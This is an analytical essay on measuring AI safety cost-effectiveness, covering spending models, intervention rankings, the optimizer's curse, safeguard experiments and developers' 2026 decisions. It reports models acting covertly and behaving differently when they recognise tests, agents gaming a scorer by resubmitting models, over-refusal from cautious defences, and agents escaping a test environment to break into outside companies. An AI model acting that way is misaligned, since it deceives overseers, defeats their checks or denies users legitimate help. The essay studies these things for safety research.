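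Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety for a year, about $290 billion, would still pay off if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0085 percentage points, since Americans' lives are worth about $3.4 quadrillion in total at $10 million each. That reduction is about two and a half times what Jones assumed, but nobody has measured the effect, and his simulations let ξ take any value from 0 to 0.99. These figures come from the March 2025 version of his paper. The abstract of his later book chapter still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, likewise argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes, without any appeal to the far future.

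### The comparison with $5,000 a life

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarised the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) One commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in the argument. The commenter argued that money spent on these charities would save far more lives, with much less doubt about whether it worked.

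The $10 million is the most that a rich country would pay to save one of its citizens, while the $5,000 is what saving someone costs. The $5,000 should be compared with the cost of saving a life through AI safety, which Jones doesn't report but which follows from his inputs. If spending $29 trillion, a year's American GDP, lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, it saves 20 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, at about $1.5 million each. That is about 300 times $5,000, so the objection holds on those inputs if only people alive today are counted.

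A measure that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so it is more cost-effective than charities that save a life for $5,000 if it costs less than $4 billion. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive could reasonably fund an AI safety project if she thinks it would reduce the risk at a lower price than that, and a donor who also counts future generations could accept a much higher price. Both still need to estimate how much the project would reduce the risk.

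Another commenter asked what Jones had assumed about that, and worried that suddenly spending $100 billion a year might leave the world worse off than spending nothing. Many people in the field already accuse one another of having increased the risk. A measure that increases the risk would need a bar of negative width, which the chart can't show.

### Safety research against preparing for blackouts

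*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (*European Journal of Futures Research*, 2021) compares the cost-effectiveness of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence with that of preparing for disasters that shut down electricity or industry across much of the world. It measures the increase in humanity's far-future potential per dollar, so an intervention scores well if it raises the chance of a long and good future, whether or not it saves many people now.

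The chart measures the two fields at different levels of spending. For preparation, it shows the average effect of roughly the first $30 million in one model and $50 million in another. For AI safety, it shows the effect of extra money once spending has reached $3 billion. This can be the right comparison for a donor with $30 million to spend, because preparation has almost no funding and AI safety already has much more, but it favours the field with less. If both problems were equally important and each doubling of spending did the same amount of good, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, a dollar spent when a field has $30 million would do 100 times as much good as a dollar spent when it has $3 billion. The order could reverse as soon as the preparation fund was full, a limit that an abatement curve would show by the width of the bar.

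### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published models of programmes that draw people into safety research. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability at her most productive, done now, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool). The formula is

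QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it, so the baseline is the careers participants would otherwise be expected to have. Most of the judgement in the estimates is in the choice of weights. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of one. Work on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts ten times as much as work on robustness, and work on stopping AI systems from seeking power counts 100 times as much. Each year of delay reduces the value of research by 20%.

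| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for young people | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

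The model estimates that the social event costs $35 per research year, making it 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist. It assumes that many attendees each shift their later work slightly towards safety, and that many of them are professors, who each count as ten scientists. A reader who worked through the published code calculated that this implies a gain of about half a research year per attendee, which they found hard to believe.

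The prize's estimated cost-effectiveness depends heavily on how relevant its topic is rated. The modellers assumed that entering the prize would move 2% of participants' later research onto trojans, raising the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15. They also modelled an imaginary prize that costs slightly less, on a topic they rated at 100 instead of 10. It scores 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times the real prize's score. They acknowledged that plausible disagreements about relevance could change a programme's result by more than a factor of 1,000.

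Whether students or professionals rank first depends on the discount rate. At 20% a year, a research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now, when a student in the middle of her degree might finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because better models will exist to study, would value a research year today at 0.23 of a research year then. The value of training the same student differs by a factor of 26 between the two views.

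*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which covers the student half of the work, reports that the modellers guessed most of the inputs at second hand "following a short moment of thought", then adjusted them until they were consistent. The Center used the models to support its decisions but didn't treat the ranking as final. On an abatement chart, the social would be a very low but very narrow bar. The Center pointed out that socials don't scale, so with more than a few thousand dollars to spend it would also want workshops and prizes.

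### Counting minutes of video

Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated what a dollar achieves when it pays for YouTube videos about AI safety. They chose videos because viewing figures are public, whereas lobbying and research are harder to count. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

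"Audience" is how influential the viewers are, usually between 0.1 and 100. "Fidelity" is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety presenter. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants people to hear. The cost includes the market value of unpaid time, minus advertising income.

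Good video channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch compared this with paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch, which would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and with a Super Bowl advertisement, which would buy about 24 after an adjustment for its American audience. Neither comparison includes the cost of making the video. The channel estimates are averages over everything a channel has made, so they don't measure the effect of an additional dollar.

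Within days, one of the creators they had scored disputed his result. Michael, who makes short TikTok videos, wrote that they had underestimated the time people spent watching his videos by a factor of ten, and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. His figures raised his score from 18, well below the good channels, to 389, above them. Abramovitch answered that 13 weeks of work at $2,000 a week came to $26,000, whether or not anyone had paid for all of it. He is right that a ranking shouldn't reward people for working unpaid, since they won't do so forever. If Michael's viewing figures are correct and Abramovitch's cost is used, the score is about 120. That is nearly seven times the original estimate, and the two hadn't yet argued about quality.

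They disagreed even more about quality. Michael objected to total weights of 0.1 for his TikTok videos and 0.2 for his longer ones, and proposed 1.0 and 2.7. Abramovitch had given Miles's audience a high weight because all of the roughly 50 people he asked to name AI safety presenters mentioned Miles first. That is some evidence of influence, though Michael thought Miles came to mind because he had been the earliest presenter.

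*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the estimate, accepts its three quality factors but rejects minutes watched as the measure, because what matters is whether viewers go on to do anything. A long video that people play in the background could score well on minutes and achieve nothing.

### Units that do not convert

| Calculation | Question | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
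| Jones | How much should a country spend? | Share of GDP a year | 8.1% on average |
| The 2021 comparison | AI safety or preparation for blackouts? | Far-future potential per dollar | Depends on how much each field already has |
| Center for AI Safety | Which programmes bring in researchers? | QARYs per $1 million | 4.7 to 29,000 |
| Chen and Abramovitch | Which video channels? | Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar | 150 to 300 for good channels |

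Analysts can convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent, but they have no comparable way to convert viewer-minutes into quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). If a good channel produces 200 minutes of viewing per dollar, it beats the NeurIPS workshop when 1,000 hours of viewing do at least as much good as one QARY, and it beats the trojan prize even when 8,500 hours are needed. A funder who believes the right number is 5,000 hours should fund the workshop first, the channel second and the prize last, while one who believes it is 500 should fund the channel first. Robert Miles's videos have led at least a few people into safety work, so viewing has some value, but a few anecdotes aren't enough to determine whether a QARY is worth 500 hours or 5,000.

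The Center for AI Safety considered measuring everything by its effect on the probability of catastrophe, which would have solved the problem, but decided that this would require strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. It chose research years instead because they are easier to check and give quicker feedback. However, this unit gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a law requiring every developer to test its models would score zero.

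### A table that puts everything on one axis

Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Intervention Effectiveness Matrix*, last edited in February 2026, ranks very different measures by a single cost. It gives six of them a cost in dollars for each 1% reduction in risk. It is the nearest thing to an abatement curve for AI safety, and its figures could easily be plotted as one. The last column below is the annual cost divided by the risk reduction.

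| Measure | Annual cost | Risk reduction | Published cost per 1% | Cost ÷ reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control (limiting the damage a disloyal AI could do) | $10m | 20–40% | $0.5–1.25m | $0.25–0.5m |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find faults) | $13m | 10–20% | $1.15–2.3m | $0.65–1.3m |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $10m | 10–25% | $1.6–4m | $0.4–1m |
| Interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) | $12m | 15–30% | $1.7–3.5m | $0.4–0.8m |
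| Governance research | $18m | 5–20% | $1.9–3.6m | $0.9–3.6m |
| Human feedback | $100m or more | 5–15% | $13–40m | $6.7–20m |

The division is wrong in all six rows of the table. The published range for interpretability fits a cost of $52 million, the figure in the page's introduction, but the table lists $12 million. Correcting the numbers moves red-teaming from second place to fourth and interpretability up to second.

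Correcting the division wouldn't make the table's figures comparable, because the percentages refer to different risks. The reduction for human feedback applies only to misuse, the one for interpretability to deception and misalignment, and the one for governance to "structural risks" such as the concentration of power. A 1% cut in one of these isn't equivalent to a 1% cut in another. Each range is also for a whole field's annual budget, so it gives an average cost but not the effect of spending another million dollars.

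The origin of the percentages is unclear. The site describes them as derived from empirical research and expert elicitation, and the text links to about 20 outside pages. But the page's data record lists no author or sources, and it contains a summary labelled as written by a language model. The page's to-do list still includes eight placeholders in the section on quantitative analysis and six in the one on limitations. In a neighbouring table, the site cites OpenAI's InstructGPT research as high-quality evidence that human feedback reduces scheming by 5%, but that research tested how well models followed instructions and didn't involve any models that schemed.

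Another model on Longterm Wiki uses a formula closer to Jones's:

value = P × R × V − C

In the formula, P is the probability of catastrophe (1% to 20%), R the share of it that research removes (5% to 40%), V the value of preventing it ($10¹⁵ to $10¹⁷) and C the cost of research, about $1 billion a year. Even the lowest inputs give a benefit of $500 billion, or 500 times the cost, and the highest give 8 million times. But the table beneath the formula lists marginal returns of 2 to 10 times. It lists 2 to 3 times for interpretability and 3 to 5 times for tests, yet the recommended allocation in the matrix doubles interpretability's share of the money and cuts the share for tests from 25% to 15%. The table also lists current spending on interpretability as $175 million.

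The disagreement with Jones is much larger. On his central inputs, removing the first 1% of the risk costs about $840 billion. The highest figure in the matrix is $40 million, about 20,000 times less. Jones was writing about extinction and the matrix covers several lesser harms, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. In both cases someone chose the number that determines the bar's height. Jones labelled his as an assumption and varied it, but a reader of the matrix could easily mistake its figures for measurements.

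### Why the winner looks too good

AI control ranks first in the matrix, and it is the only measure whose estimate the site marks as low in confidence, calling the effect "theoretical, untested". This may be a coincidence, but noisy estimates tend to produce this pattern. Choosing the top-ranked measure partly selects for overestimation, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

Suppose that ten measures are equally good and that an analyst's estimate of each is wrong by an independent random factor. The errors are lognormal with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between a tenth of the true value and ten times the true value. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Ten to the power of 1.54 is about 35, so the top measure will typically look about 35 times better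 than it is. A donor who chose it would do as well as with any other measure, but she would expect about 35 times as much safety per dollar as she would get.

| Typical error in each estimate | 3 measures | 10 measures | 100 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.8 times too good | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Factor of 3 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 16 |
| Factor of 10 | 7 | 35 | 320 |

The expected exaggeration at the top grows with the length of the list, so an analyst who adds more speculative ideas to be thorough makes it worse. A factor of ten is a reasonable guess for this field. One creator's corrections to his own viewing and cost data multiplied his score by more than 20, and the Center for AI Safety thought that views on relevance alone could change a result by a factor of 1,000.

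Only errors that differ between estimates cause the curse, because errors that all the estimates share leave the order unchanged. Differing errors may explain part of the shortfall that Fowlie and colleagues found in Michigan. The weatherization programme relied on its software to choose which work to fund, so work with overestimated savings was more likely to qualify.

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, by more if it is noisier. If t is the spread of the measures' true values and e the spread of the errors, both in powers of ten, then

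likely true advantage = (apparent advantage)^k, where k = t² ÷ (t² + e²)

If the true values of safety measures typically differ by a factor of 3 (t = 0.48) and the estimates err by a factor of 10 (e = 1), then k is about 0.19, and a measure that looks 35 times better than average is probably about twice as good as average. This result depends on t, which the analyst also has to guess.

When every estimate is equally noisy, this correction lowers the top bars but doesn't change their order. It can change the order when some measures have better evidence than others. For example, an untested measure might look ten times better than average, with an error of a factor of 10, while a tested one looks four times better, with an error of a factor of 2. After the correction, the untested measure is probably about 1.5 times better than average and the tested one about 2.7 times. The raw estimates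 would rank the untested measure first.

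## Experiments that measure what AI safeguards achieve

Each bar on an abatement cost curve requires a baseline, a reduction and a cost. The calculations of safety per dollar relied on a guess for at least one of them. Researchers can measure some of these numbers by experiment, but few experiments measure all three for the same safeguard.

### A baseline from the laboratory

The biology trial that Parry and colleagues' forecasters tried to predict measures part of a baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. The 153 novices had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 who could use language models (5.2%) finished all three tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

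The trial estimates how much help models give without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. That is the most help a filter could take away, but the trial doesn't test a safeguard.

The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but this estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only nine successes. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The table applies both estimates to 1,000 novices, of whom 66 would succeed with the internet alone.

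| Estimate | Ratio | Successes with language models | Successes averted by a filter that removes all the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed results, low end | 0.24 | 16 | −50 |
| Observed results, central | 0.79 | 52 | −14 |
| Observed results, high end | 2.62 | 172 | 107 |
| Pooled model, low end | 0.69 | 45 | −20 |
| Pooled model, central | 1.32 | 87 | 21 |
| Pooled model, high end | 2.35 | 155 | 89 |

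If the filter cost $1 million for these 1,000 attempts, each averted success would cost about $48,000 on the pooled model's central estimate and $11,000 at the high end. At the low end, the filter would avert none. Even a perfect filter would have this range, because the uncertainty is about the harm, not how well the filter works.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some partial results favoured the language models. In cell culture, 69% of people with a model succeeded, against 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier.

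Tests on a computer give a much higher baseline than the laboratory does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An analyst who used this baseline instead of the laboratory one would credit a filter with a much larger effect. But answering questions correctly is very different from growing a virus. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube above any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

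The laboratory figure also differs from the real baseline. Models have improved since mid-2025, which would raise the baseline, but an attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which would lower it. The participants didn't have to do either.

### A reduction in tests and a reduction in use

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment that measured both a baseline for covert actions and a reduction from it. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI looked for these actions with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They then trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting.

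To test whether the training carried over to new situations, the researchers used more than 180 test environments built by people who had not made the training environments. OpenAI ran a separate test on conversations that resemble real use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't.

| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction in percentage points | Share removed |
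|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 97% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 | 55% |

OpenAI warns against comparing the last row directly with the others, because it used a different method. But an analyst drawing a bar on a cost curve needs the reduction in real use, and would have to extrapolate it if only the top two rows were available. Removing 97% of the deception in the realistic conversations would have cut it by about 30 percentage points, but the measured cut was 17. Similarly, insulated homes in Michigan saved less energy than the auditors' software had projected.

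The causes are different, though, because a model, unlike a house, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo checked whether this mattered by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being evaluated, and rarer when they added such passages. The models also recognised tests more often after the training, so part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may be due to that recognition. Ordinary training to make models more capable also made them recognise tests more often, which suggests that the problem will grow.

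The Michigan researchers could also use utility bills to measure the true savings, but a model's covert actions leave no such record because the model is trying to hide them. Training that removes scheming can produce the same test results as training that teaches a model to scheme more carefully. OpenAI tried to tell the two apart by reading the model's reasoning, which works only while that reasoning is honest and legible.

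OpenAI doesn't report what the training cost or how it affected the models' usefulness. The experiment therefore gives a rough estimate of the bar's width (the amount of abatement) but not its height (the cost per unit).

### Ranking methods on a shared test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put many methods through the same tests, so their results can be ranked. They chose ten failures:

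- sycophancy, or agreeing with users against the truth
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- prompt injection, or following instructions hidden in data the model reads
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve and three to five public benchmarks. Five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour and send it to a separate program for scoring.

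The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve all of them. Closing 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 50%, closing 80% and 20% gives 40%, and closing 100% and 0% gives 0%.

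The score already accounts for the baseline, so methods for the same failure can be compared in a common unit. Scores for different failures aren't comparable, because half the gap in sycophancy and half the gap in deception involve different harms and often different models.

Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked or held a fellowship, reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

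Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The people had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure averages six people's proposals. The agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human one.

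The humans also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The agents tried to exploit this noise. The researchers found 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. For these reasons, Anthropic treats the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labour in which AI finds promising methods and people refine them. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

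A benchmark ranking is useful only if the order holds elsewhere. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different places in the ranking. In Petri, one AI model holds long conversations with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model then scores the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
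|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmark scores were enough to distinguish good methods from bad ones, but not to pick out the best method. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains level off.

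Using fewer benchmarks makes the ranking much worse. When the agents could optimize for only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On a second benchmark the method closed 2% of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 12%. A cost curve based only on the first benchmark would show a wide bar for a method that achieves almost nothing on the other two.

### What the search cost, and what the methods cost

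Chen and colleagues report that an agent uses about $4 an hour of paid access to the Claude model, and that they paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours therefore cost $960 per failure, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours, at a cost of about $130. These figures exclude the cost of graphics processors, and 150 attempts of half an hour each take about 75 hours of processor time.

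All of this is the cost of finding a method, but a developer would also want to know the cost of using one. Every method had the same training budget, so training costs can't change how they rank on a given failure, but some methods may damage the model's other abilities more than others. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check was coarse, since it counted only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in the winning models for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the consistent direction suggests a real alignment tax that the ranking leaves out.

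In a larger run, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters against ten kinds of harm at once. The best method allowed under the researchers' rules had a safety score of 21.6. Another scored 48.0 and was better on nine of the ten harms, but the rules excluded it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of the 73 excluded methods, 69 failed this check. A developer willing to accept more refusals could have more than doubled the safety score, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the value placed on avoiding a refusal.

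Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, but many important problems have no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks whose results are hard to judge, automated research could contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leading developers to believe wrongly that they have succeeded. A bar based on such research could look as reliable as the others on the chart.

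### Defences compared on safety and cost together

Some experiments from 2026 come closer to a full cost curve, because they test several safeguards against the same attacks and record the resources each one uses. *CapLite* (2026) does this for prompt injection on 15 small models. It measures cost in tokens, the short pieces of text by which companies usually charge for AI models.

| Defence | Tokens per task | Tasks completed under attack per million tokens |
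|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 17,100 | 16.9 |
| DRIFT | 28,100 | 12.4 |
| Progent | 63,400 | 6.4 |
| IPIGuard | 60,500 | 5.9 |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 2.9 |

An agent with no defence used 28,000 tokens per task, more than CapLite, so CapLite is a negative-cost measure, at least by this count. CapLite's developers ran the comparison, and others have yet to confirm the result. The ranking in the last column takes account of useful work but not successful attacks. No attacks got past CapLite and only 20 of 13,935 got past CaMeL, so comparing those two on cost is fair. DRIFT comes second, but it stopped every attack on only four of the 15 models. Ranking it above CaMeL implicitly gives little weight to successful attacks.

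*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) compares five defences that developers can use during fine-tuning to protect a model from tampered training data.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Seconds per training step | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-mix | 0.5% | 56.0% | 2.98 | 23.7 |
| Lookahead | 1.0% | 7.6% | 3.16 | 32.6 |
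| Lisa | 1.5% | 21.2% | 2.71 | 29.4 |
| SafeDelta | 4.0% | 14.8% | 2.73 | 23.7 |
| AsFT | 87.0% | 12.8% | 2.87 | 34.0 |

Lisa is the fastest, Safety-mix stops the most attacks, and Lookahead refuses the fewest harmless requests. Taylor's dominance test removes none of the five, because none is at least as good as another in every column. Even AsFT remains, although 87% of attacks succeed against it, because it is faster than Lookahead and refuses fewer harmless requests than the other three. Computing time differs by at most 17%, so a sensible buyer would mostly weigh successful attacks against refusals.

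Results for one model may not apply to another. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), one way of giving agents predictions about their actions lowered safety scores on two models and raised them on a third. A stricter version raised the third model's safety score by 5.8 points, but lowered its task completion rate by 4.7 points and needed more computing. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six guardrails for AI systems that control robots or similar machines, and likewise found a trade-off between stopping attacks, staying useful and running efficiently.

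*SentryBench* (2026) tests agents for public-safety services, where refusing a request can be as dangerous as obeying an attacker. A cautious setting changed the rate of successful attacks by at most 3.7 percentage points and made two models refuse essentially every urgent emergency. One of them, GPT-5, had let no attacks through even without the setting, so the setting prevented none and raised refusals from 62.5% to 100%. A more selective defence, TGCC, cut GPT-5's refusals to 37.5%. SentryBench combines attacks and refusals into one score weighted by harm, and the cautious setting does worst on every model. This produces a single ranking, but someone first has to decide how many refused emergencies are as bad as one successful attack.

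## What AI developers' decisions show about the cost of safety

The experiments on safeguards provide little evidence of what a safeguard costs the company that adopts it. Developers know more about this than outsiders do, and in 2026 they repeatedly had to decide whether to delay or withhold their own work. Their decisions and explanations are evidence about whether some safety work pays for itself and whether some costs more than any developer will accept alone.

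### Alignment work that earns money

LessWrong's reference page *Alignment Tax* treats a tax of zero as the best case, because a developer that loses nothing by making a system safe has no reason to release an unsafe one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that the tax can be negative because some alignment methods make a system more capable. A company would then adopt those methods even if it cared nothing about safety.

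The main example is training on human feedback, which made GPT-4 far more useful and also better behaved. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that their alignment training improved the abilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. OpenAI's first InstructGPT model also did worse on some tests of question answering and translation, but the company recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Whether the method has a negative cost therefore depends on the size of the model and the details of the training.

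Readers of the essay objected that it counts profits from the rest of the training as profits from the safety part. Human raters reward answers for being helpful as well as harmless, and one commenter expected that a company could have them reward only helpfulness without losing any capability. Suppose the full programme costs $2 million and brings in $12 million, a profit of $10 million. A version without the harmlessness ratings might cost $1.5 million and bring in $13 million, because the model would refuse fewer requests. The full programme has a negative net cost, but its safety component costs $1.5 million in lost profit.

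Another commenter argued that spending on alignment is still a tax if the developer could buy the same gain in capability for less some other way, just as Dow Chemical could be right to pass over a profitable efficiency project if the money would earn more elsewhere. A further objection is that a method can make money without helping safe AI more than dangerous AI. If a safe system would take ten years to build and a dangerous one eight, a discovery that saves two years on each leaves the dangerous one two years ahead and brings it closer. The reply to this comment accepted the distinction and defended only methods that, by their nature, improve safety and capability together.

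### What a paying measure adds

A safety measure that developers would adopt for profit anyway adds nothing beyond the baseline. *The case for a negative alignment tax* supports this objection, saying that the leading developers probably adopted training with human feedback because competition required it, not out of concern about catastrophe.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* offers a partial answer. An alignment windfall is the opposite of an alignment tax, and companies can respond only to the taxes and windfalls they know about. Economists have tested the same kind of explanation for the energy efficiency gap. If it is right, a research grant has a bar of some width on the cost curve even when the method it discovers is profitable. For example, if a method prevents 10 incidents a year and a company would have found it two years later anyway, the grant prevents 20 incidents.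 A few companies that test training methods every day probably overlook less than millions of householders do, so they may find such a method soon without the grant.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano assessed his own work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He was lead author on a 2017 paper that later work on human feedback built on. He stood by his reasons for doing the work between 2017 and 2020 and found the arguments that it had done overall harm unpersuasive. But he rejected the idea that progress on human feedback is automatically progress on alignment.

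The discussion beneath the essay was mainly about the baseline, meaning what would have happened without Christiano's work on RLHF. One participant was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF", and thought that the team behind ChatGPT would have arrived at it or something equally good. If that is right, Christiano is less open to the charge of speeding up dangerous technology, but he also loses most of the credit for making models safer.

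The charge that human feedback sped up AI capabilities resembles the rebound effect. Another participant guessed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, with an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The participant attributed most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback. The opposing view was that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. If so, human feedback deserves little credit or blame.

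The $10 billion figure is a guess, but increased use can offset a safety gain. If training halves the harm done per use and people then use the model three times as much, total harm rises by half. A method that removes a share r of the harm per use no longer reduces total harm once use grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r), which is 2 for a method that removes half and 10 for one that removes 90%. Developers can also use up a safety gain by moving faster, though not necessarily out of greed. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that anyone could tell a lab's leaders from outside safety researchers by how they trade capability against safety.

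Later in 2023, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* argued that the method offers new capabilities but leaves many old problems unsolved, and called on developers to disclose more about how they use it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* concedes that human feedback probably won't keep working as models grow. Few people therefore expect human feedback, the best example of a safety measure that benefits developers, to be enough.

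### Decisions to wait, and decisions not to

A developer that chooses to delay a model must think the delay is worth its cost, and one that refuses must think it is not. If the developer had a real choice and safety was its reason, its decision sets a limit on the price it puts on safety, though it doesn't reveal the exact price.

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its own AI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Another breach might have cost OpenAI more than the weeks of paused training, so the decision shows that a pause can be cheaper than carrying on just after an incident. It is weak evidence of what the same pause would have cost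 a month earlier, when it might have prevented the breach.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. The delay may be expensive, but a company whose agents had just attacked other firms might have struggled to get a good price for its shares anyway.

In April, Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public, saying it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. The decision gave up sales but also advertised the model's capabilities. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) reports that sceptics see such announcements as business strategy. If they are right, publicity offset part of the cost, and the safety benefit needed to justify withholding a model is smaller than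 the lost sales suggest.

In February, by contrast, Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, which was never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the change as a move into "triage mode". This is the clearest evidence of cost in the record, because Anthropic made a safety commitment and then dropped it when it expected the cost of keeping it to be too high.

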